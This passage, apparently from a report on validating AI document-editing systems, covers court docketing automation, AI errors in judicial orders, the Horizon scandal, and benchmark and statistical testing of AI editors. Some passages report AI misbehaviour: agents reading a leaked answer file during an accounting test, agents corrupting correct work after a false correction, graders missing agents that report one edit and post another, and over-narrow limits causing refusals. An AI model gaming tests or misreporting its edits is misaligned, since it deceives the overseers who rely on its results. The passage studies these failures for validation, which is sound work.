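In the year to April 2024, the robots handled 18,358 filings in three of the county's civil courts and 12,755 in its probate courts, more than any human employee. The county did not run them at weekends, so that staff could catch up.

Tyler, which sells the software, reports that the robots returned only 1.19% of filings in one group of courts and 1.78% in the other. These return rates don't measure errors, because a robot that accepted every defective filing would return none.

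The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* reports that the same company's software in Texas got about 60% of its decisions right at first and now gets almost 95%, after staff reviewed its decisions and the developers adjusted it. The center calls this better than human performance but doesn't give the human figure. At 95%, Tarrant County's 31,113 automated filings would include about 1,560 wrong decisions. Many of those may have been trivial, such as a poor choice of filing code. Staff spent less time on review as the software improved, so they would have had fewer chances to catch the rest.

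Palm Beach County in Florida has published a better result from a narrower test. In 2018, its staff tried the software on a few document types, audited every document it processed, and found it 98% to 99% accurate, according to Thomson Reuters' *Humanizing Justice*. The county now automates more than 50,000 documents a month, and people review about half of them, Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket* reports. According to a presentation by the South Dakota Unified Judicial System, 42% of filings receive no human review.

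If the software were still as accurate as it was in the pilot, it would make 500 to 1,000 mistakes a month. If those mistakes were spread evenly across filings, people would never see 210 to 420 of them. The true number could be lower, since the office presumably sends its hardest documents to people, or higher, since the software now handles case types that the pilot didn't cover. The only way to find out is to repeat the 2018 audit on a sample of filings that nobody reviews.

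In Maricopa County, Arizona, software compares the confidence levels of two document-reading systems to determine whether to involve a person, according to the Clerk of the Superior Court's *AI Initiative*.

### AI errors in court orders

Court orders get closer scrutiny than routine filings because the losing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In 2025, this scrutiny led to the discovery that staff of two US federal judges had used AI.

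On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to the court about errors in his opinion. According to a letter from Grassley (2025), the senator who investigated this case and another, the opinion contained quotations that the defendants denied making, attributed quotations to decisions that didn't contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cases. Neals withdrew the opinion and later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that a corrected opinion in late August reached the same result.

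The other order blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Judge Henry Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the head of the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order. The court docketed an early draft on 20 July 2025, before the usual checks, and replaced it three days later after the state's lawyers pointed out errors. Wingate removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it, and had the replacement noted in the docket entry. He had earlier called the mistakes "clerical". Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that in October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated a later injunction in the case and ordered the case reassigned.

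In both cases the opposing lawyers did the checking. They had read the cases, knew what their own clients had said, and didn't work for the judge. This is close to independent validation, but it happened only after publication and only because the errors hurt someone with a lawyer. Nobody in a similar position checks for a misfiled certificate of service in Palm Beach County.

Neals had banned generative AI in his chambers verbally and has now put the ban in writing, FedScoop reports. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it. The second clerk works for the same judge, so this is not outside review. The printing rule is a good check against invented cases, because staff can't print them from Westlaw, but it would not catch an order that names the wrong parties. To catch that,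 someone would have to compare the draft with the docket.

### Professional duties and court policies

Courts and registries mostly rely on making a particular person responsible for the work. They have no equivalent of the bank guidance on model risk.

The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the Mississippi draft reached the docket. The guidance, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarised for the Senate, warns against delegating decisions in cases to AI, recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and reminds them that they are accountable for the result. It also encourages courts to consider defining which tasks approved tools may perform. New York's state courts adopted an interim policy for judges and staff that October (Ballard, *A Code of Artificial Conduct*). But Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam,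 Training Lags* (2026) reports that each of the 94 federal districts sets its own AI policy, and that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that required AI training for judges.

Lawyers' duty to check what they file predates generative AI. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing in federal court vouches for it, and a judge can punish a signer who didn't check it. Bar rules also make lawyers responsible for supervising junior colleagues and assistants. Florida's Supreme Court added warnings about generative AI to the comments on those rules in 2024, according to *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), an order from Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit in Palm Beach County. The order requires people who file documents to disclose their use of generative AI, but it is not addressed to the clerk's office.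 *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025), from the Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court, confirms that the office uses AI to process and index court records.

These duties suit a lawyer or judge who uses AI to draft one document and can read it before signing. They are much less useful for docketing software, which is meant to spare people from reading everything. A bank validator would ask for an error rate, a list of the documents on which the software fails, and the authority to suspend it. None of these duties requires a clerk's office to provide any of those things, and the EU AI Act's high-risk category for courts excludes purely administrative work. A registrar at least has a statutory duty to compensate people for mistakes. A clerk's office could adopt the bank approach voluntarily, and Palm Beach County did much of what that approach requires in 2018, when it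 audited its whole pilot.

In August 2025, federal rule-makers published a proposed Evidence Rule 707 for comment. It would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's work on AI rules has run into disputes over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI, and that officials are close to shelving it.

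### The Post Office Horizon case

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless the other side produces evidence that it wasn't. The worst known consequence of this presumption involved Horizon, an accounting system without AI that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999.

Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of thousands of Post Office branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of them, and the Post Office made them pay for shortfalls. Faults in the software sometimes produced shortfalls when no money was missing. In 2015, for example, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash, but Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving the accounts £24,000 short.

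Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and in the early version of Horizon some of these changes could appear under the subpostmaster's user ID. The Post Office denied for years that remote changes were possible. An AI editor that works under an employee's login would create the same confusion over who made an entry. This is a good reason for BNY to give its digital employees their own logins.

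Prosecutors relied on Horizon's figures to prove theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, most of them in cases that the Post Office brought itself, and some went to prison. A defendant could use evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly, but the error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. A subpostmaster who didn't know about a fault was unlikely to ask for the log that recorded it.

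More than 500 subpostmasters eventually sued. In the Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software faults had caused shortfalls on many occasions and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without subpostmasters knowing. He also found that the original version of Horizon, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in May 2024. The statute excluded prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which, with the Post Office's support, took about 100 subpostmasters to court over benefit fraud. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported that critics were still accusing the department in July 2026 of delaying its review of those cases.

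The presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required prosecutors who wanted to use a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Commission reasonably argued that complex systems are difficult to certify and that a certificate from someone who doesn't understand the system proves very little. But a court can ask for useful evidence without asking for a guarantee. The barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues have proposed that a party relying on a computer system should first disclose its known faults, its security audits and its records of past errors. If these disclosures raise doubts, the party would have to prove that the evidence is nevertheless reliable.

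In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It wanted to deal with complex software without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every breathalyser reading or text message. The consultation closed that April with the presumption still in force.

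## Testing an AI editor before it may change live records

An institution can find many of an AI editor's faults by testing it on copies of old files, where a wrong entry harms nobody. Bank guidance such as SR 26-2 names the parts of a validation but doesn't explain how to test software that edits a loan file. Research on document-editing agents, most of it from 2026, supplies much of the method. It also shows why it isn't enough to run a few hundred typical documents through the editor once and read its replies.

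### Permitted actions

Testing starts with a list of what the editor may do, because a validator can't check for forbidden changes until someone has defined them. The loan editor might be allowed to change the interest rate and its start date, but only on the loan named in the amendment. It might be forbidden to delete entries or alter the audit trail. Any amendment that requires changes beyond these permissions goes to a person.

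*RevGuard* (2026), a research system for editing documents, sets limits like these separately for each edit. They specify which version of the document the edit applies to, which files the agent may change, how much it may change in total, and which passages must stay unchanged, word for word. The agent can preview and undo its work but can't loosen the limits while a change is pending. Because one language model drafts the limits and another reviews them, they can be so broad that they let unrelated changes through or so narrow that the agent refuses work it should do. A bank whose AI editor does only one job can write most of the limits by hand once and reuse them.

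How an edit identifies its target also matters. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested 640 edits to 224 real Python files, simulating ways a file can shift after an agent reads it but before its edit is applied. Edits that gave a line number landed in the wrong place without warning 99% of the time. Edits that quoted the surrounding code never did so under strict matching, because the software rejected an edit if it couldn't find the quoted text. Under looser matching, about 2% landed in the wrong place.

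In a loan database, the instruction "Change row 214 to 6.5%" alters the wrong loan if someone has inserted a row above it since the AI editor read the table. "Change the rate on loan 20714 from 6.0% to 6.5%" either changes the right loan or fails with an error message. A validator can test this by inserting a row after the editor reads the table and before it makes the change.

### Cases with known answers

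Each test case needs a source document, a copy of the records before the edit, and the correct records afterwards. Old files are the obvious place to find test cases, but the entries staff made at the time are not reliably correct. If an employee in New York misread a London date in 2023, the error is still in the database, and the test would mark an AI editor correct for repeating it.

Whoever writes the reference answer needs the whole file, including the cover email, because the PDF alone doesn't show whether 03/01/2026 means January 3 or March 1. Two people should write the answers separately and then resolve any differences, because even experts disagree. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked AI models' accounting work on 1,687 yes-or-no points, and all three agreed on 89.2% of them.

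Tests on typical documents can also miss rare faults. Suppose 1% of the bank's amendments come from British lawyers who write dates in figures, and the editor reads every date in the American order. Since 132 of the 365 dates in a year are ambiguous, the editor would get about 0.36% of all amendments wrong. A random sample of 500 amendments would include none of these about one time in six, and the editor would pass. But a validator who asked where amendments come from and picked ten British ones would catch the fault 99% of the time. The bank needs both kinds of sample, because hand-picked cases can expose faults that a random sample misses, but only a random sample can estimate how often faults occur.

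In some test cases, the editor should make no edit. If an amendment is dated 03/01/2026 and has no letterhead or covering note to show whether that means March 1 or January 3, the editor should refer it to a person. It fails the test if it guesses, even correctly. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents damage correct work when someone wrongly tells them that it contains an error. To test the loan editor for this, the validator could add an email in which the borrower insists that a correct rate is wrong, and check that the editor leaves the rate unchanged.

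The editor must also have no access to the answers. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) describes an accounting test in which agents search a company's books for planted errors. In the first version, agents could open a file that listed the types of error, and they did so in most of the runs the researchers later audited. In the second version, the set of scanned documents could give a clue about whether an error was present. Models that read the scans as images appeared to have an advantage, but it disappeared once the researchers removed the clue. A bank that builds its test cases from old files could easily leave the final ledger, or a later email about the correction, in the folder it gives the editor.

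### Scoring the whole record

An AI editor's reply can be true while the record is wrong. In the hypothetical result below, the editor reports that it has raised the rate to 6.5%, effective 3 January 2026.

| Field | Before | Correct result | Editor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Rate start date | 15 June 2024 | 3 January 2026 | 3 January 2026 |
| Late-payment fee | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
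| Maturity date | 15 June 2029 | 15 June 2029 | 15 June 2029 |

Someone who read the reply, or checked only the two fields in the amendment, would pass this edit, but software that compares every field with the expected result would fail it because of the late-payment fee.

This kind of scoring needs a fresh copy of the records for every run, so that one run's mistakes don't affect the next. *Anchor* (2026) shows that this is practical with real business software. Its benchmark has 300 tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source system for orders, stock and invoices, and each task starts with a new database.

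The comparison should also use the record as other software will read it. A Word file is a compressed bundle of XML files, and some agents in *WordInferBench* (2026) edited the XML directly and repacked the bundle. The XML edit could look correct, but Word could still fail to open the file or drop the changes without warning.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) uses the term frame clause for a rule that everything outside the requested effect must stay the same. The loan editor's late-payment fee breaks such a rule. The researchers wrote these rules for the tools in existing benchmarks and checked whether the tools behaved as documented. One tool was documented to return an error message if certain checks failed, but someone had disabled the code that enforced this. A validator should therefore plant a few forbidden changes in the test records to make sure the scoring software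 detects them.

Unrequested changes are a known problem when AI edits legal text. *RCBSF* (2026), a study of automated contract revision, counts how often its system rewrites clauses that carried no risk. When the researchers withheld the exact wording of the target clause, the system often changed unrelated clauses that shared keywords with it.

But some edits should lead to others. A higher interest rate changes the payment schedule, and a new definition in a contract changes every clause that relies on it. The expected result has to include these consequences, or the test will fail an editor that correctly makes them.

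In *LEDGER*, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six models on whether references and terms stayed consistent after an edit to a long document. On average, 41% of edits met all the criteria when the model received the whole document, and 78% did when it received a map of which passages depend on which. The comparison probably overstates the map's benefit, because the models with the whole document could change only the targeted section. About one edit in five still failed with the map, so an AI editor needs to be checked for this kind of consistency.

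Errors also differ in cost. Theodoro and Theodoro score their test in Brazilian reais. A missed error costs the statutory penalty, adjusted for some types of error by the chance of an audit, and a false alarm costs R$250 of an accountant's time. A lender could price errors by the interest it would lose or have to refund. A misdated amendment on a $2,000,000 loan would then count for far more than a misspelled street name. Errors in public registers are harder to price because strangers bear much of the cost.

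### DELEGATE-52

Writing correct answers by hand takes a lot of work. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, avoids this by using pairs of edits that cancel out. For an accounting ledger, one instruction might tell the model to split the entries into separate files by expense category, and the next to merge them back into a single ledger. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger, so the model's result can be checked against the original.

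The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, from ledgers and recipes to computer code and crystallography files. It has 310 sets of documents and 2,125 editing tasks. The main documents are short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word), and come with related files that the model should ignore. Each of 19 models made ten pairs of edits in a row, or 20 interactions, each in a new session with no memory of the last.

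To score the results, the researchers wrote a parser for each kind of document. Each parser turns the text into structured data and scores how closely its meaning matches the original, from 0 to 100. Harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks don't affect the score. If part of a document is removed, its score must fall by at least the same proportion.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, with tools |
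|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the test, but it and the other two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of document content by the end. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions for GPT-5.4, its score kept falling, to 58.7.

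The overall loss of 19 points in 20 interactions averages about 1% per interaction, but a few bad rounds, in which a document lost at least ten points, accounted for 80% or more of it. After 20 interactions, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had included at least one such round. A validator who tested a single edit on each file would see mostly perfect work, so some test cases should apply 20 successive amendments to the same loan file.

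The stronger models' errors were also harder to spot. For the weakest models, most of the loss came from missing content, which shortens a document. For the two Claude 4.6 models, only 22% to 27% of the loss came from missing content, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

Ledgers belong to the benchmark's structured-records category. In a separate test of single pairs of edits, GPT-5.2 averaged 91.5 on that category, 97.3 on science and engineering files, and 89.9 on everyday documents. Ledgers were also one of five document types in a test of document length. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for documents of about 10,000. A company's general ledger for one month can be much longer than 10,000 tokens.

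Four OpenAI models scored lower when they could read and write files and run Python than they did without these basic tools. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes this setup as simplified and warns against treating it as representative of production systems, which can add verification loops and specialised tools. The warning is fair, particularly because an editor that can change only two named fields cannot corrupt the rest of a ledger. DELEGATE-52 is therefore better evidence that editors need strict limits than of how often an editor with such limits makes errors.

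The researchers also tested whether an AI judge could replace the parsers. GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parsed scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.47 when they excluded the easy cases, in which the document had become much shorter or longer. AI judges tended to overrate damaged documents that still looked much like the original. Judges can do better on narrower questions. The judge in *APEX-Accounting* decides whether an answer meets a single criterion, such as stating the right total, and matched the experts' majority verdict 97.1% of the time.

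A test without an answer key can miss an error that the model later reverses. Suppose one instruction tells the model to write all dates in words, and the next tells it to turn them back into figures. A model that reads dates month-first would turn 03/01/2026, meant as 3 January, into 1 March 2026 and then back into 03/01/2026. It would get a perfect score even though the intermediate file was wrong. The benchmark's designers assume that errors rarely cancel out like this, which is reasonable for random slips but not for a consistent misreading. Scores may also be slightly too high because the model had carried out only part of the instruction in about one in six of the steps the researchers checked.

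Microsoft calls the benchmark a stress test, not a measure of overall capability. It reports losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models but less than 1% for Python code. The developers have since replaced all three frontier models. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 16 months later, so current models would probably do much better. The newest models' published scores come from other kinds of test. For example, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 38.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 30.3% on a set of professional spreadsheet problems. Those problems test whether a model finds the right answer in a workbook, but not whether it leaves the rest alone.

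### Accounting and legal benchmarks

*APEX-Accounting* comes from Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, and Ramp, whose accounting agent posts entries for its customers. Its 160 tasks are set in ten invented companies at the end of a month. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and planted contradictions in the companies' files. On average, a model has to find and read 7.5 files per task, and the grader checks about 14 yes-or-no points.

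Nine models each attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 56.4% of the points, followed by Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6%. On data entry, the category closest to an AI editor's work, Fable 5 scored 58.6%. Mercor chose tasks on which three earlier frontier models had done badly, so these scores understate how well the models would do on ordinary bookkeeping.

The consistency results are more worrying. The most consistent model got only 2.6% of tasks (about four) completely right in all eight attempts. Another model got 21.5% completely right in at least one attempt. An institution that ran each case only once would learn little about which tasks a model could do reliably.

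In the published example, a law firm had paid costs on its clients' behalf. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the firm's record of these costs with its general ledger, found a balance of zero in both, and reported that they matched. But somebody had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses instead of client costs. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that showed the firm could recover the fees.

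Benchek and colleagues grade only the model's final message, so an agent that described the right journal entry but posted a different one could get full marks. The benchmark also leaves out tasks in which the agent should stop and ask a person. The score is a useful guide to how well a model understands accounting, but a bank can't treat it as a test of how safely the model edits books.

Theodoro and Theodoro, of Avenza Cloud, compared AI agents with rule-based software. They generated a year of records for each of 30 synthetic Brazilian companies and planted errors in them. In their first study, the rule-based checker's misses and false alarms cost an average of R$9,140 per company. The better of two AI agents made mistakes costing R$12,331, even though it could run the same checks and had access to the leaked file. In about 40% of runs, the agents used all 60 of their allowed actions without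 reporting anything. In a later study with better rules, the software's mistakes cost R$108 per company when the scanned documents were clean, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent.

The researchers describe all these results as exploratory. In one exception, an AI agent beat the rules by R$7,514 per company after the researchers reworded the planted errors. All of that advantage came from a change in how delivery stamps showed the date. The rules couldn't read a month written as a word, so they missed all 15 of these errors, while the agent found them all. Once someone had written a rule for the new wording, the software could find them too. An institution should therefore run a simple script on the same test cases before it pays for an AI editor, to see which documents the script can't handle.

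*APEX-Agents* (2026) tests models on long tasks from corporate lawyers, investment bankers and consultants. In January 2026 the best model completed 24.0% of them at the first attempt. *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, from Mercor, now lists GPT-6 Astra at 67.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 67.4% on the corporate lawyers' tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable with January's, which covered all three professions. The lawyers' tasks include research and advice as well as contracts, so a model could score well and still enter the wrong renewal date in a database.

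### How many clean edits are enough

Suppose an editor makes no mistakes in a random sample of *n* edits. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a small sample can miss rare errors. If the true rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* edits are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean sample 5% of the time:

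(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean edits in the sample | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors per million edits at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |

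An editor with a perfect score on 500 old amendments could still make six errors in every thousand edits. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 edits without an error, and at that rate an editor that makes a million changes would still make 1,000 mistakes. The true rate may be much lower than the upper bound, but the test can't show this.

One mistake in 2,995 edits raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. To show 0.1%, an institution would then need about 4,740 edits with no more than that one mistake. It should choose the sample size in advance. If the builder fixes the fault, the count starts again with new documents, because the repaired editor will handle the document that exposed the fault correctly.

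Rerunning a document doesn't count as a new edit. If a bank runs 300 amendments ten times each, it has 3,000 results but only 300 documents, and the upper bound on the error rate for future documents is still about 1%. Theodoro and Theodoro handle this correctly by treating each invented company as one observation, however many times an agent audits it.

Repeat runs show whether the editor gives the same result each time. Results can vary because AI applications sample their answers, and coding agents also choose their tools afresh on each run, so the same file may be processed differently. An editor that reads a certain document correctly nine times out of ten will usually pass a single run, but has only a 43% chance of completing eight without a mistake. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) tested eight AI applications on office documents, with ten trials per scenario.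 Documents with silent omissions misled four of the applications in all ten trials. Testers can detect such consistent errors only by comparing the results with the answer key.

Errors in the answer key limit what a test can show. If the key is wrong for one document in 200, the test can't establish an error rate of one in 1,000 until someone has investigated every disagreement between the key and the AI editor. Even where they agree, both may be wrong, if the editor and the person who wrote the answer misread the document in the same way.

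If each good answer takes ten minutes to write, one person would need about 500 hours to write 2,995, and two people each writing the full set separately would need 1,000 hours in total. A large bank can spare that time for an editor that commits its own changes, but a small clerk's office probably can't. The office might instead test the editor on 299 edits, which would take one person about 50 hours to write answers for. If the editor makes no errors, the test supports a 1% upper bound on its error rate. The office could then have staff approve every change before it takes effect.

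### When the vendor updates the model

Test results apply only to the version tested. Many AI editors rely on a model that runs on a vendor's servers, and the vendor can replace it without changing the institution's software. The earlier results then give some reason for optimism, since new models are usually better on average, but the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to the new model.

An average can also hide changes that matter. Suppose the old model and the new one each make three mistakes on the same 3,000 documents. The old model's mistakes were on scanned amendments, so the bank may have started sending those to a person. That safeguard doesn't help if the new model fails on amendments that cover two loans at once. The validator should compare the two models' results for each document and examine every one that changed.

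Changing the software around the model can also cause failures. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) added more agents to a system of cooperating agents, then retested tasks the system had already solved. The system now failed some of them. The way it divided work among its agents had changed by 25% on the tasks it failed, compared with 13% on the tasks it still solved. Most of the extra change didn't come from sending work to the new agents by mistake. A bank that gives its loan editor a new tool, or a new assistant to read scanned documents, should therefore retest old cases that seem unrelated to the addition.

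Retesting costs much less than the first test because the institution already has the correct answers to the test cases. But a vendor that sees the same cases after every update can tune the editor to pass them, perhaps without meaning to. The institution should keep some cases private, replace some for each retest, and prohibit the vendor by contract from training on any of them.

Frequent updates also raise the chance that a bad version will pass. A version with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 edits without a mistake. If a vendor released twelve such versions in a year and the bank tested each on fresh documents, the chance of at least one passing would be 46%.

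The simplest protection is a contract that lets the institution stay on the tested version until the new one has passed. If the vendor won't agree, the institution can suspend the editor's permission to commit changes from the day of an update until the tests are complete, and have staff approve each proposed edit during that time. Reviewing a sample of live edits can catch some of the problems the tests missed.

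## Comparing the system with a challenger model

A challenger model is a second system that gets the same inputs as the one in use, so that their outputs can be compared. With an AI editor, someone has to work out the right entry only where the two systems disagree. A bank can then compare 10,000 live edits with less work than writing the correct entries for 500 old ones. The method comes from consumer lending, where it worked differently.

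### Champions and challengers in credit scoring

Since the late 1960s, lenders have used behavioural scores, which predict from customers' recent payments whether they will default. In *Time will tell*, Thomas, Ho and Scherer describe how lenders use these scores to test ways of dealing with people in arrears. The lender randomly assigns most of its customers to the existing policy, called the champion, and a much smaller group to a new one, the challenger, until it is clear which works better.

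Fair, Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, began selling software for champion/challenger experiments in the mid-1980s, according to Cohen's company history, *Fair, Isaac and Company*. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* recommends giving a challenger less than 10% of cases, so that a bad policy affects few customers.

In an early test in 1989, researchers at GE Capital challenged the company's debt collection managers, as the champion, to recover more money than a program called PAYMENT. The program decided whether each late payer would get a recorded message, a live call or no contact. The managers and the program worked on separate sets of accounts. After a few months the program was 7% ahead, or about 9% counting the calls it had saved, according to the American Economic Association's *The quiet revolution in debt collection* (2017).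 GE Capital then used the system across a business with more than $12 billion in outstanding credit, as its developers reported in *Managing Consumer Credit Delinquency in the US Economy* (1992).

The contest between debt-collection strategies needed separate accounts because once a customer had received a stern phone call, the lender couldn't observe how they would have responded to no contact. Success was easy to measure by the money collected. Two AI editors, by contrast, can process the same loan amendment without affecting each other, which makes the comparison much more sensitive, but there is no later payment to show which editor was right.

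Banks also compare models without experimenting on customers. In SR 11-7, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve called this benchmarking and included it in ongoing monitoring. A discrepancy between a model and its benchmark was a reason to investigate, but it didn't prove the model wrong, since the benchmark was only another prediction. A close match counted in the model's favour, though the agencies warned that it could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies moves benchmarking to the assessment of a model's design and drops the warning from that passage. The warning matters more for AI editors than for credit models, because a credit model's mistakes eventually show up as loan defaults.

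### Running two editors on the same file

A parallel run of two editors has five steps:

1. Software copies the current record and gives both systems the same file, including the covering email and anything else the incumbent (the system in use) would normally see.
2. The incumbent edits the live record as usual. The challenger edits only the copy, and has no way to send invoices, emails or public filings.
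3. Software compares the two end states field by field, including fields that neither system had any reason to touch. It ignores differences of format, such as 6.5% and 0.065.
4. Where the end states differ, a person works out the correct entry from the source document, without knowing which system produced which version.
5. The person records the verdict and corrects the live record if necessary. Software then refreshes the copy before the next file.

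The challenger can process every file because its mistakes stay in the copy. FICO's 10% limit is unnecessary until the challenger starts to change live records.

In the fourth step, the reviewer must be free to decide that both systems are wrong. Suppose a letter says a new interest rate starts on 03/01, which the incumbent enters as 1 March and the challenger as 3 January. A reviewer who has to pick one will see the London letterhead, read the day first and choose January. But if the covering email postponed the change to 1 February, neither entry is right. The reviewer also shouldn't know which system is the incumbent, since people who have worked with a system for a year may give it the benefit of the doubt.

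Refreshing the copy stops one early mistake from causing a new disagreement every time the same loan comes up, but it also means the challenger never works with records that contain its own errors. DELEGATE-52 showed how damage can build up over successive edits, so the bank should also run one batch without refreshing the copy.

Files that a system refers to a person need a separate count. Otherwise a challenger could look very accurate by declining every difficult amendment.

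### Possible challengers

| Challenger | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | Can read any document the incumbent can | May misread the same documents |
| Rules engine | Staff can read and correct its rules | Fails on wording that nobody planned for |
| Simpler statistical model | Gives a probability for each possible reading | Needs past cases with known answers, and covers few fields |
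| Human team | Can phone the person who wrote the document | Slow and expensive |

A second language model is the easiest challenger to set up and covers the most fields. It is also the most likely to repeat the system's mistakes, because language models tend to get the same items wrong even when the models come from different companies.

A challenger can be useful even if it is much weaker than the incumbent. A rule that stops every amendment with an ambiguous date and a British sender can't edit anything, but it would catch the error in the loan example, which a much more capable language model might repeat. Rules also miss some cases, such as the months written as words in the Brazilian accounting tests, so a bank can use a language model as the general challenger and add rules for known problems.

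The challenger might be a statistical model that estimates the chance that a date puts the day before the month, using the sender's country and the dates in the sender's earlier documents. The 2026 US guidance would probably cover this statistical model, but not the language model it is used to check.

Human teams make mistakes too. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review that found that inspections of software code and design documents caught 57% of defects on average. Paying people to repeat every edit also costs too much to continue for long. The best time to compare an AI editor with a human team is before the AI editor goes live, while staff are still doing the work anyway. In that comparison, the staff are the incumbent and the AI editor is the challenger.

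### What 300 disagreements show

Suppose a bank runs two editors in parallel on 10,000 amendments and reviewers settle every disagreement correctly. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Edits |
|---|---|
| Both systems made the same entry | 9,700 |
| Challenger right, incumbent wrong | 180 |
| Incumbent right, challenger wrong | 100 |
| Both wrong, with different entries | 20 |

The challenger won more often, but the bank needs to know whether luck could explain it. McNemar's test (1947), the usual test for paired results like these, uses only the 280 edits that exactly one system got right. If the systems were equally accurate, each of these edits would be like a fair coin toss, and the challenger would win about 140, with a standard deviation of √(280/4), or about 8.4. It won 180, which is 40 more than expected, or nearly five standard deviations.

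McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance. With *b* wins for the challenger and *c* for the incumbent, it simplifies to

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (180 − 100)² / 280 = 22.9.

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the systems were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in a million runs, so the challenger is better on the disputed cases.

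The calculation assumes that the 280 edits are independent, but edits to paperwork often are not. Suppose 90 of the challenger's 180 wins came from one London law firm whose template the incumbent always misreads. Without that firm's amendments, the challenger would have won 90 and lost 100, and the statistic would fall to 0.5. The bank would have found one fault in the incumbent, which a single rule might fix, and no evidence that the challenger is better at anything else. Reviewers should therefore group the disagreements by sender and document type before anyone calculates a statistic.

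The bank should also decide in advance how long the run will last. A team that recalculates the statistic every evening and stops as soon as it passes 3.84 will pick a winner between two equally good systems much more than 5% of the time.

The 9,700 agreements are a bigger problem. When two systems make the same entry, they are either both right or both wrong, and nobody opened those files. The run does show that the challenger made 80 fewer errors than the incumbent, because any shared errors count equally against both. But it doesn't show how many errors either of them made:

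| Shared errors among the 9,700 agreements | Incumbent's error rate | Challenger's error rate | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 22.9 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 22.9 |
| 500 | 7.0% | 6.2% | 22.9 |

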